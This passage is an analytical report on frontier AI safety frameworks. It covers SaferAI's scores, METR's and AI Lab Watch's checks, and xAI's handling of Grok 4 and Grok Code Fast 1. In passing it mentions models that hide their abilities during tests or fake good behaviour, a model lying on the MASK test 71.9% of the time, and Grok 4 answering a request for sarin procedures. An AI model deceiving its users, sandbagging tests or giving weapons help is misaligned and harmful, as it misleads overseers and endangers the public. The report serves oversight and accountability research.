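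## Scoring frameworks against risk management standards

SaferAI uses scores to try to distinguish firm promises from vague ones, which marks of "present" and "absent" can't do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, scores the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. METR looked for what the leading AI companies already had in common, while SaferAI assessed how many of the precautions usual in aviation, nuclear power and finance the AI companies had promised to take.

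### A standard from older industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) adapted those precautions to AI and is the source of SaferAI's standard. Three of the people who wrote it, including SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, are also among the scoring paper's six authors, so SaferAI is largely holding companies to its own standard. SaferAI defends the standard by noting that many of the practices had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues.

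The standard has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification means finding what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet, and working out step by step how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to tell when a model exceeds it. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who decides about risk, who challenges and audits those decisions, and what the company reports to its board and the public.

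Older industries became safer largely by learning from accidents. SaferAI argues that AI companies may not get that chance, because some harms could be global or irreversible, a model's abilities can improve abruptly, and a model might hide its abilities during tests. If so, AI companies need to plan further ahead than aviation or nuclear power did. But these differences also weaken the comparison with older industries. Engineers have spent decades studying how reactors can fail, and practices that work for reactors may not work for a model whose abilities surprise its own developers. SaferAI accepts some of this and says that managing AI risk may require methods that don't exist yet.

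### Risk tolerance and the two kinds of indicator

Three terms from the standard account for many of the low scores.

A **risk tolerance** is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

A **key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, and for AI it is usually a model's capability. OpenAI's framework includes a fairly precise indicator for AI that improves AI. A model crosses the threshold if it helps produce a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, five times as fast as in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

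A **key control indicator** measures how well the safeguards work. An example is the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) that succeed, which must stay below 1%.

If a model reaches the threshold on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach the threshold on the control indicator, and if they can't, the company pauses. Suppose a company adopted the $500 million tolerance for cyberattacks. It would work out how criminals might use its model to cause that much damage, and estimate the score on a hacking test at which the danger would exceed the tolerance. It would then estimate how many jailbreaks could succeed before the remaining risk became too high. Critics could identify which of these estimates they disputed.

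METR judges that nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, which are risk indicators in this sense. Most of the frameworks lack a measurable requirement for safeguards and a risk tolerance that would justify where the threshold is set. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds and explain how they arrived at them, but not to state a probability or a jailbreak rate. A company could therefore get a low score from SaferAI without breaking its Seoul commitments.

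### How SaferAI arrives at a score

SaferAI divides the four dimensions into 65 criteria: nine for identification, fifteen for analysis and evaluation, twenty-one for treatment and twenty for governance. Because the dimensions have equal weight, the average identification criterion counts more than twice as much as the average treatment criterion. SaferAI also weights the criteria within each dimension by how important it thinks they are. Covering the known risks is worth 5% of the total score, about twelve times as much as telling the public what risks the models pose.

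Each criterion has a checklist, and the company gets one of seven scores on it.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sparse, underdeveloped detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
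| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the two ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to tell silence from a passing mention than to tell scores in the middle apart.

Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". SaferAI argues that a framework should set a company's practices before a danger appears, while people inside and outside the company can still object to them. On some criteria, a company can make up for weak wording by letting outside auditors check what it does.

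Anthropic's score for its safeguards against misuse shows how the numbers combine. It got 50% for defining the safeguards precisely, weighted at 60%, and 25% for evidence that they would be good enough, weighted at 40%, which gives a combined score of 40%. A strong process for outside verification could have replaced that score, but Anthropic got only 10% for outside verification, so the 40% stood. This group of criteria is worth about 4.4 of the 100 points, and Anthropic earned 1.75.

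One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that similar passages from different companies had received similar scores. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), SaferAI published the quotations it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The reviewers all came from the author team, so the published reasoning is the main protection against a mistake or bias they share.

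### The results

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. The last column of the table, which is not from SaferAI, gives the average of the first three dimensions to show how much each company's position depends on governance.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
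|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
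| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

Anthropic's four scores average 34 and OpenAI's average 33. Without governance, Anthropic's average falls to 29 while OpenAI's stays at 33. OpenAI would have come first if SaferAI had given governance a weight of less than about 19% instead of 25% and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions. No weight is obviously correct, so it is safer to say that these two companies are well ahead of the rest than that Anthropic has the best framework.

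Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which METR also graded. In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment, Anthropic released version 3 and dropped its promise that it would pause development even if competitors continued. The score is therefore of little use for judging Anthropic's current policy.

### What the frameworks leave out

SaferAI's scores for governance vary widely, but outside governance nearly all the companies have the same gaps.

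SaferAI looked for a commitment to search for new kinds of risk before a model's release, including by giving testers time to explore the model without a fixed list of things to look for. No company scored above 10%. Only Amazon, G42 and Nvidia got any points, for saying that testing might reveal something new. The criterion is reasonable, because OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated team effort to find and add new categories of risk, though its current framework doesn't.

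Companies did better at explaining how known dangers could unfold. Meta publishes scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI lists five steps in using AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. But no company publishes estimates of how likely its scenarios are.

Risk tolerance is the second gap. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several frameworks do set a threshold for how severe the harm must be. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company states what probability of such an outcome it would accept. What OpenAI has written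 is consistent with accepting either a one in a million or a one in ten chance of a thousand deaths.

SaferAI also scored eight companies at 10% or below on measurable thresholds for risk, and none above 10% on measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that five leading companies had since published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It urged Anthropic in particular to replace its qualitative thresholds.

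The third gap concerns loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. SaferAI looked for positive evidence that a model wouldn't cause harm even if it were able to, and for credible plans to obtain such evidence. The median score was 6%, the lowest in risk treatment. OpenAI scored highest, with 30%, because it lists what its safeguards should ensure, for example that a model can't carry out tasks on its own. Anthropic promises to develop a positive case for safety but doesn't explain how, and Google DeepMind writes that it is researching approaches. Researchers haven't solved the problem either, so it is hard to see what a company could honestly have written to earn 90%. A company could at least name the level of ability at which it would need a solution, which is an item on SaferAI's checklist.

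Some companies also tie their standards to their competitors'. In the version SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. It promised to acknowledge that overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. SaferAI warns that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company's baseline falls when another cuts corners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had raised the opposite concern in June 2025, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns can be valid, because a clause can be sensible for one company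 but harmful if every company adopts it, and this is a fairly good argument for a shared rule.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company earned on each criterion. The ceiling is 54%, three times the median. Anthropic could therefore gain 20 points by copying other companies. The 46 points above the ceiling are for things that no company has written down.

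SaferAI gives the ceiling as 51% in its discussion and conclusion, but 54% fits its own definition. The difference seems to come from the analysis and evaluation dimension, for which SaferAI uses 28% in those sections, the score of OpenAI, the best single company. Combining the best scores from different companies gives 39% for that dimension. The average across the four dimensions (47%, 39%, 54% and 75%) is then 54%.

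The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for analysis and evaluation. SaferAI attributes this to companies being able to adopt risk committees and auditors from other industries, while nobody yet has good ways to measure the risks of AI. If so, companies could improve governance with existing practices, but better analysis would require new research. This explanation is plausible, but the researcher who did the initial scoring for governance didn't do it for the other three dimensions, and slightly more generous scoring by that researcher would explain part of the gap.

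On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Cohere, which ranked last overall, scored highest for prioritizing the most severe and likely risks. Naver, second to last, scored 90% for promising to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Only Anthropic scored higher on testing frequency, with the only 100% among the 780 scores. Leading developers could copy these passages. But SaferAI points out that a company may find it easier to write an ambitious promise if its models are unlikely to trigger it.

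The ceiling is probably a little too high, because it uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, and the best score will sometimes be the result of generous marking.

### Objections, and how SaferAI answers them

An obvious complaint is that SaferAI scores documents rather than conduct. It ignored model cards (the reports that companies publish with their models) and research papers, although it had counted them in its first ratings in 2024. Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022 but received no credit because its framework doesn't mention the practice. SaferAI replies that a paper may describe a single experiment, whereas a framework commits the company to an ongoing practice. Relying on frameworks alone is also fairer to small companies that publish little. SaferAI admits that this method will score careful companies with thin documents too low and careless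 companies with detailed documents too high.

SaferAI also argues that its criteria cover things a company should make public, so a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. Although this is a claim about the framework and not the company, it is still useful for the Seoul commitments because the companies promised to be open about how they carry them out.

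SaferAI also concedes that it checks whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can earn a good score for a capability threshold that is far too high, or for hiring incompetent auditors. To detect this, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform. In practice, the scores seem to reflect both existence and quality, since the upper steps of the scale require expertise and rigour. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities partly because OpenAI described them with "nuance and expertise", which doesn't show that it uses them well.

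The scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so it has two further researchers review the scores and publishes its reasons. On the promise to pause, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI calls this wording heavily hedged but gave it 50%, one of the four highest scores. Microsoft scored 25% or less, even though it promises outright to pause development and deployment when it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. This is probably because SaferAI's checklist also covers how a company would withdraw a model already in use, which xAI's sentence at least touches on. A reader who only wants to know which company has made the firmer promise to pause would still get the wrong answer from the scores.

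The paper also contains more than one set of scores. In its main results, OpenAI leads on analysis and evaluation with 28% to Meta's 27%, but in the detailed table at the back, Meta leads with 30% to OpenAI's 25%. Some governance scores also differ. For example, OpenAI's is 35% in one place and 39% in the other. These discrepancies are small and don't change the overall ranking, but they are larger than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

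No company comes close to meeting the standard, which makes a score of 34% hard to interpret. SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark on purpose. It argues that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and it accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some defenders of flexible frameworks argue that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, because the company wrote them before it understood the danger. SaferAI answers that this depends on what a framework is for. A company that is still learning may need loose wording, but outsiders can't hold it to such wording, and laws are increasingly written on the assumption that they can.

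This seems right, though it makes 100% a poor point of comparison. Every company scored 0% on three of the 65 criteria. One of these requires a risk tolerance stated entirely in numbers, which may be beyond what anyone can currently estimate. Another requires a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which a company could make now. Both kinds of failure count the same in the total score. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it includes only what at least one company has written.

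### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It discloses this in footnotes but doesn't report having an outsider score that framework instead. Even if SaferAI scores honestly, a company it advises will tend to write what SaferAI looks for.

METR, which had no part in this scoring, found all nine of its elements in G42's framework, so the document has some substance. But six companies got all nine, so METR's results aren't evidence that G42 belongs near the top of that group. G42's third place also depends on its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. Without that dimension, G42 would be fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

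The conflict of interest has less effect on the peer ceiling. In the detailed scores, G42 ranks first without a tie on only three criteria, two on governance and one on protecting models from theft. Leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points.

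## Checking promises against conduct

METR and SaferAI study what companies have written. Checking whether a company did what it wrote requires comparing a dated promise with evidence of what the company did afterwards. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch helps with this by providing a scorecard and a page of commitments, including the Seoul ones. The two aren't connected, so a company can presumably break a promise on the page without losing points on the scorecard.

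### The list of promises

Stein-Perlman announced the page on 31 May 2024, ten days after the Seoul pledges. He was collecting promises that bear on extreme risks, plus others that seemed notable, and he asked readers to send him any he had missed. He wrote that companies should sometimes explain how they plan to handle a situation, but should keep such plans separate from binding commitments. Many frameworks blur the two with phrases like "we intend to", so a checker has to decide whether a company that didn't do what it intended has broken its word.

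A list like this preserves the wording of a promise but doesn't show whether the company kept it, which usually takes longer to determine. Stein-Perlman's findings about xAI, for example, take up a long blog post of their own.

### The scorecard

Stein-Perlman released the current scorecard on 26 May 2025, along with a new website about companies' risk assessments. For the scorecard, he listed actions that he thinks would improve safety and collected public information on whether seven companies were taking them. He grouped these criteria into categories, then weighted the criteria and categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how much they reveal about a company. A category can therefore get a low weight simply because outsiders can't see much of it. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that some important variables are hard to measure and that the criteria aren't exhaustive.

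The table gives the range of the latest scores in five categories, with medians calculated from the seven companies' scores.

| Category | What companies should do | Highest | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| Scheming | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power | 8% | 2% | 2% |
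| Safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| Misuse | Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through the company's servers | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable state-level attackers | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Companies probably did best on research because publishing it is normal in the field and outsiders can easily see it. The security standard is extreme, since a company should be ready to withstand the world's best hacking operations by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. Five of the seven companies scored zero on security, which doesn't mean they leave their models unguarded.

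Every category in the scorecard except research is at least partly about preparation for something that hasn't happened yet. Outsiders can't see most of that work until the company describes it, so even a scorecard that rates what companies do depends a good deal on what they choose to announce.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, which is a reasonable complaint because the percentages depend on one person's weights. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls"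 and endorses the words more than the numbers. The scores are probably most useful for finding the categories in which companies differ, where the underlying information is worth reading.

He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though according to a notice on the front page, he might return or hand it to someone else. The latest issue of his newsletter listed in *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, is from the same month. The scorecard therefore describes companies as they were in mid-2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and SB 53 took effect. The list of commitments is presumably out of date too.

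### Why a company should announce what it intends

Stein-Perlman argues that announcing good actions makes companies more likely to follow through, earns them credit, and may encourage competitors to copy them. He also wants companies to demonstrate afterwards that they are doing what they announced. He accepts that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, but thinks companies can still make useful promises by tying them to warning signs. For example, a company that doubts its models will ever help anyone build a weapon loses little by promising to act if tests show that they can. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments work this way.

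One objection to recording promises is that it punishes the companies that make them. Mistral AI had published no framework by December 2025, so it had no thresholds to break. xAI had published a numerical threshold, so a checker could find it in breach. If vague or silent companies never appear in a list of broken promises, the list will encourage other companies to follow their example.

xAI's own documents show how easily a company can retreat. In the draft framework that xAI (2025) issued in February, it wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. It also "would" shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. In the August version, xAI wrote "may" in both places. There is no evidence that fear of outside checkers caused the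 change, but a company that wanted to avoid being caught would make the same edit.

Still, the objection is much stronger against a bare count of broken promises than against keeping records at all. A checker can record withdrawn and weakened promises as well as broken ones, so that replacing "would" with "may" also counts against the company. A company that signed in Seoul would break a promise by staying silent, because it agreed to publish a framework. And a scorecard like Stein-Perlman's gives a company no points for avoiding commitments.

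SB 53's fines make the problem harder. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in SaferAI's scoring paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, that the law is still unclear about what counts as breaking a framework. A company that makes precise promises takes on more of that legal risk than one that doesn't.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI's conduct in 2025 is a good test of the method because the company published a draft framework, a final framework and two model cards within about six months. The check starts with a deadline. In its February draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The Midas Project took the deadline to be 10 May and pointed out that xAI had missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. All this took was a calendar and a missing document.

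In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The company later described the model as a large step up in dangerous capabilities from its earlier models. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed the omission almost immediately. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and complained that nobody could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor. xAI didn't respond when Fortune (2025) raised the matter and mentioned the company's Seoul pledge.

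It is unclear whether xAI broke a promise, because its wording was weaker than the criticism suggested. In its February draft, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" certain kinds of information, including benchmark results for "relevant audiences" after major releases. The draft was also meant for "future models not currently in development". Grok 4 came out about five months later, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI was already working on it in February. The Seoul text also gives little basis for calling this a broken promise, since companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments but not to publish a report with each model.

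The missing card showed poor openness but was weak evidence of a broken promise. xAI failed more clearly by releasing a new flagship model when the finished framework it owed under the Seoul commitments was five months late.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the release and on the same day as the final framework. This settled whether xAI would publish any results. It didn't settle whether xAI had assessed the risks before deployment, as paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires. The results are for the versions of Grok 4 "now available" to customers, and xAI credits many of them to safeguards in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. xAI may well have tested the model before July, but nobody could confirm it from a card about the product as it stood in August.

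In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published in September 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. When he tested the model after xAI announced new protections, it still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it later stopped doing so. Yet xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even when users tried to trick it.

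Both findings could be accurate. xAI built its test from queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes, and a bare question about sarin includes no stated intent to hurt anyone. Stein-Perlman suspected something like this. One query is weak evidence about a model's safeguards in general, but it was enough to show that the low percentage covered fewer dangerous questions than a reader might assume.

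### The cyber thresholds that disappeared

The draft framework also contained numerical limits, and Grok 4 exceeded most of them. The table compares the draft's examples with the final framework's limits and with the results for the version of Grok 4 that business customers use.

| Test | What it measures | Example limit, February draft | Grok 4 | Limit, August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Success on 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | None |
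| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 50% | 79% | None |
| VCT | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | 60% | None |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice knowledge useful for biological weapons | 65% | 87% | None |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 47% | None |
| MASK | How often the model lies under pressure | Below 50% | 43% | Below 50% |

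Grok 4 broke no limit that xAI had adopted, because xAI's draft gave each limit as "X%" with an example in brackets, and xAI said it would choose the actual thresholds in a later version. It may be partly true that xAI built a model that failed the company's own tests and then deleted the tests, as it appears, but the documents don't prove it.

It is also unclear whether the limits applied to a model with its safeguards on or off. The draft called safeguards adequate "only if" the model's performance stayed within the thresholds, which suggests testing with them on. But for the August card, xAI switched the safeguards off before running the cyber and biology tests. Stein-Perlman noticed the ambiguity too. If the limits applied to a model's raw abilities, they were very low. The draft gives GPT-4, a model from 2023, a score of 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber, which would already have exceeded the limit.

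xAI's handling of cyberattacks in the final version is more worrying than Grok 4's scores. xAI kept both hacking tests on its list of benchmarks but set no limit for either. It argued instead that independent testers had given its models realistic tasks that require finding and chaining many exploits, and that the models remained below the level of a human professional. It concluded that training and instructing the models to refuse clearly criminal requests was enough for now, and promised to reassess the risk in future releases.

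That argument is reasonable, since a long chain of exploits resembles a real attack more closely than a quiz does. But it is based on the models of August 2025, and companies use thresholds to determine when such an assessment no longer holds. Without one, xAI could keep releasing more capable models and decide each time that the risk was still acceptable.

Outsiders also had little chance to examine the evidence. According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the Grok 4 card named Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as a tester. Within two days, xAI removed the name without announcing the change or updating the date on the document. It kept the claim about third-party testing, so readers who saw only the revised card couldn't tell from it whom to ask. There may be an innocent reason for the removal, such as the institute not wanting its name used.

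Stelling and colleagues also argue that without a log of changes to a framework and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening. xAI seems to have improved on this with its model cards. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, dated 12 August 2026, has a changelog that lists corrections made five days later, including one to the MASK result. Checkers should still save dated copies of such documents.

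### Grok Code Fast 1

Of the limits in the table, xAI kept only one from the draft, and it later broke that one. The limit is based on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions in which a model has a reason to lie. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the mammoths again in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its two answers contradict each other.

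xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the final framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model meant for programming. The promise and the result were both in xAI's own documents, and the result was almost 22 percentage points over the limit.

xAI didn't mention the limit in the card. It noted that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4 and suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training teaches the model to answer everything that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. The result didn't "currently pose serious concerns", xAI wrote, because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. It judged the overall risk to be low, partly because the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability it had measured.

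This is a reason not to worry about the result, but it doesn't show that xAI kept its promise. The limit as written makes no exception for coding models or weak ones, and xAI acknowledges in the same card that customers can use the model for general chat. xAI could have argued openly for an exception, since its February draft had allowed that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. That would have been much better than not mentioning the limit.

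AI Lab Watch spotted the discrepancy, and the technology news site The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the site it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is a little harsh, since xAI published the number that revealed the breach. If xAI had left the MASK result out of the card, nobody outside the company would have known, which again suggests that checkers should treat missing results at least as severely as bad ones.

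xAI seems to have broken the Seoul commitments as well, though this is less certain. Its threshold was a score on a test, and the model did not meet it. A more lenient reading is possible because Paragraph IV relies on the company's own assessment of the remaining risk, which xAI assessed as low.

Stein-Perlman thought the limit itself was nearly worthless. He argued on AI Lab Watch that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable model will secretly pursue goals of its own. Lying about mammoths because the instructions call for salesmanship is a different problem, and a model hiding its goals could behave perfectly in a test. He also thought 50% was far too high, especially since a model that doesn't lie on MASK isn't necessarily honest. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. The rest of its responses were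 evasions or fell into other categories.

The breach is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Grok Code Fast 1 was, but stronger evidence of how xAI treats its own limits. The company exceeded this one within a week of publishing it, even though complying would probably have been easy. There is no strong reason to expect xAI to do better when a limit is harder to keep.

### A security claim that outsiders can't check

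Some of what xAI wrote can't be marked as kept or broken. In February it wrote that it intended to have enough security in place to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. In August it said it had done so but offered no evidence.

Stein-Perlman didn't believe xAI's claim. On the day xAI made it, news reports revealed that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The following week, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. The second incident is more relevant to model theft, because a determined outsider could bribe or threaten an employee with that kind of access. But xAI's claim covers only "critical model information", which may not include everything in the repository, so even the download doesn't show that the claim was false.

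AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI could support its claim without helping thieves by letting an auditor examine its defences and comment on them publicly, or by publishing the results of simulated break-ins with the sensitive details removed. Without such evidence, a checker can only record the claim as unverified.

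## What the checks found about internal governance

In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to set up internal accountability, and in paragraph VII they promised to tell the public about it. Outsiders can't watch a company make decisions, but they can at least read what it has written about who decides, who can object, and who makes sure that staff follow the framework.

METR found accountability in all twelve published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who did SaferAI's scoring, gave the same twelve companies between 7% and 49% for governance, with a median of 20%. The results differ because METR credits any company that describes some kind of oversight, whereas SaferAI compares each company with what a bank or a nuclear operator would have.

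Neither result covers the eight signatories without a qualifying framework. Leaving them out is slightly unfair to IBM, because its summary of how it governs AI is about the subject of paragraph VI.

### METR's accountability mark

METR defines accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight that encourages a company to carry out its policy properly. This can include internal governance (deciding who is responsible), compliance mechanisms that give staff a reason to follow the policy, scrutiny by outside experts, and openness about results. A company doesn't need all four to get the mark. The table sorts the passages METR quotes for each company.

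| Company | Who is responsible | How staff can report breaches | Outside scrutiny | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Anonymously, to that officer | A roughly yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | Summaries of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Roles in an appendix, with a Safety Advisory Group | Through its policy on raising concerns | Outside testing, if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | Test results and its reasons for major releases |
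| Google DeepMind | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | Information for governments, as an aim |
| Magic | Its engineers, and a staff member who reports to the board | None quoted | Outside advisers, "potentially" | None quoted |
| Naver | A working group and the board | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Meta | A leadership team | None quoted | Outside experts, "where appropriate" | None quoted |
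| G42 | A governance board of four office-holders | That board investigates reports | None quoted | None quoted |
| Cohere | The chief scientist | None quoted | Customers may run their own tests | Model documentation |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Existing channels, anonymously if staff wish | None quoted | Capabilities, evaluations and risk level of each model |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | None quoted | None quoted | Evaluation results with each launch |
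| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | To government agencies, about imminent threats | None quoted | Notice to the police, which it "may" give |
| Nvidia | Teams with authority to intervene | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have an entry in every column. A company with an empty cell may still have the arrangement, since METR notes that some companies may deal with governance in separate policies. METR also quotes some relevant passages elsewhere, such as G42's promise of a yearly external review, which appears under policy updates.

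The entries in the first column also vary a good deal. G42 lists the four posts on its governance board: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Nvidia writes that its governance structures "clearly define roles and responsibilities" but doesn't say what the roles are or who holds them. Nvidia may have assigned these roles, as paragraph VI requires, but it has told the public little about them, although paragraph VII requires disclosure.

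METR's mark is weak evidence that a company kept the promise. All twelve companies with a framework received it for writing something about oversight, and it would have been surprising if one hadn't.

### SaferAI's twenty criteria

SaferAI divides governance into twenty weighted criteria. The table shows how much each contributes to the governance score, who scored highest, and the median score. Most of the medians are calculated from the paper's detailed scores, since the paper doesn't report them.

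| Criterion | Share of governance score | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner for each key risk | 6% | Microsoft, 75% | 10% |
| A risk committee of managers | 6% | G42, 90% | 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether a model may proceed | 6% | Six companies, 75% | 63% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 6% | Nvidia, 75% | 25% |
| An executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 3% | Anthropic, 75% | 0% |
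| A committee that advises management on risk | 3% | OpenAI, 90% | 5% |
| A system for tracking risks | 3% | OpenAI and Nvidia, 75% | 25% |
| People who can challenge management | 3% | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, 50% | 10% |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 3% | OpenAI and Anthropic, 75% | 25% |
| A central risk department | 3% | Nvidia, 50% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 10% | Microsoft, 50% | 0% |
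| External audit | 10% | G42, 90% | 10% |
| A board committee on risk | 10% | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 10% | Anthropic, 75% | 0% |
| Leaders who stress safety | 3% | Anthropic, G42, Amazon and xAI, 50% | 25% |
| Risk culture | 3% | Nvidia, 75% | 10% |
| Channels for raising concerns | 3% | Anthropic and G42, 90% | 5% |
| Public reporting on risks | 2% | Several companies, 75% | 50% |
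| Public description of governance | 2% | Microsoft, 90% | 50% |
| Sharing information with peers and governments | 2% | Anthropic and G42, 90% | 25% |

The four criteria on audit and oversight make up 40% of the governance score, and the typical company scores almost zero on them, which largely explains why the median is only 20%. Companies did much better at describing their governance to the public, but the three openness criteria together make up only 5% of the score. A checker who cared mainly about paragraph VII might have given them more weight.

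### Who decides, and who can object

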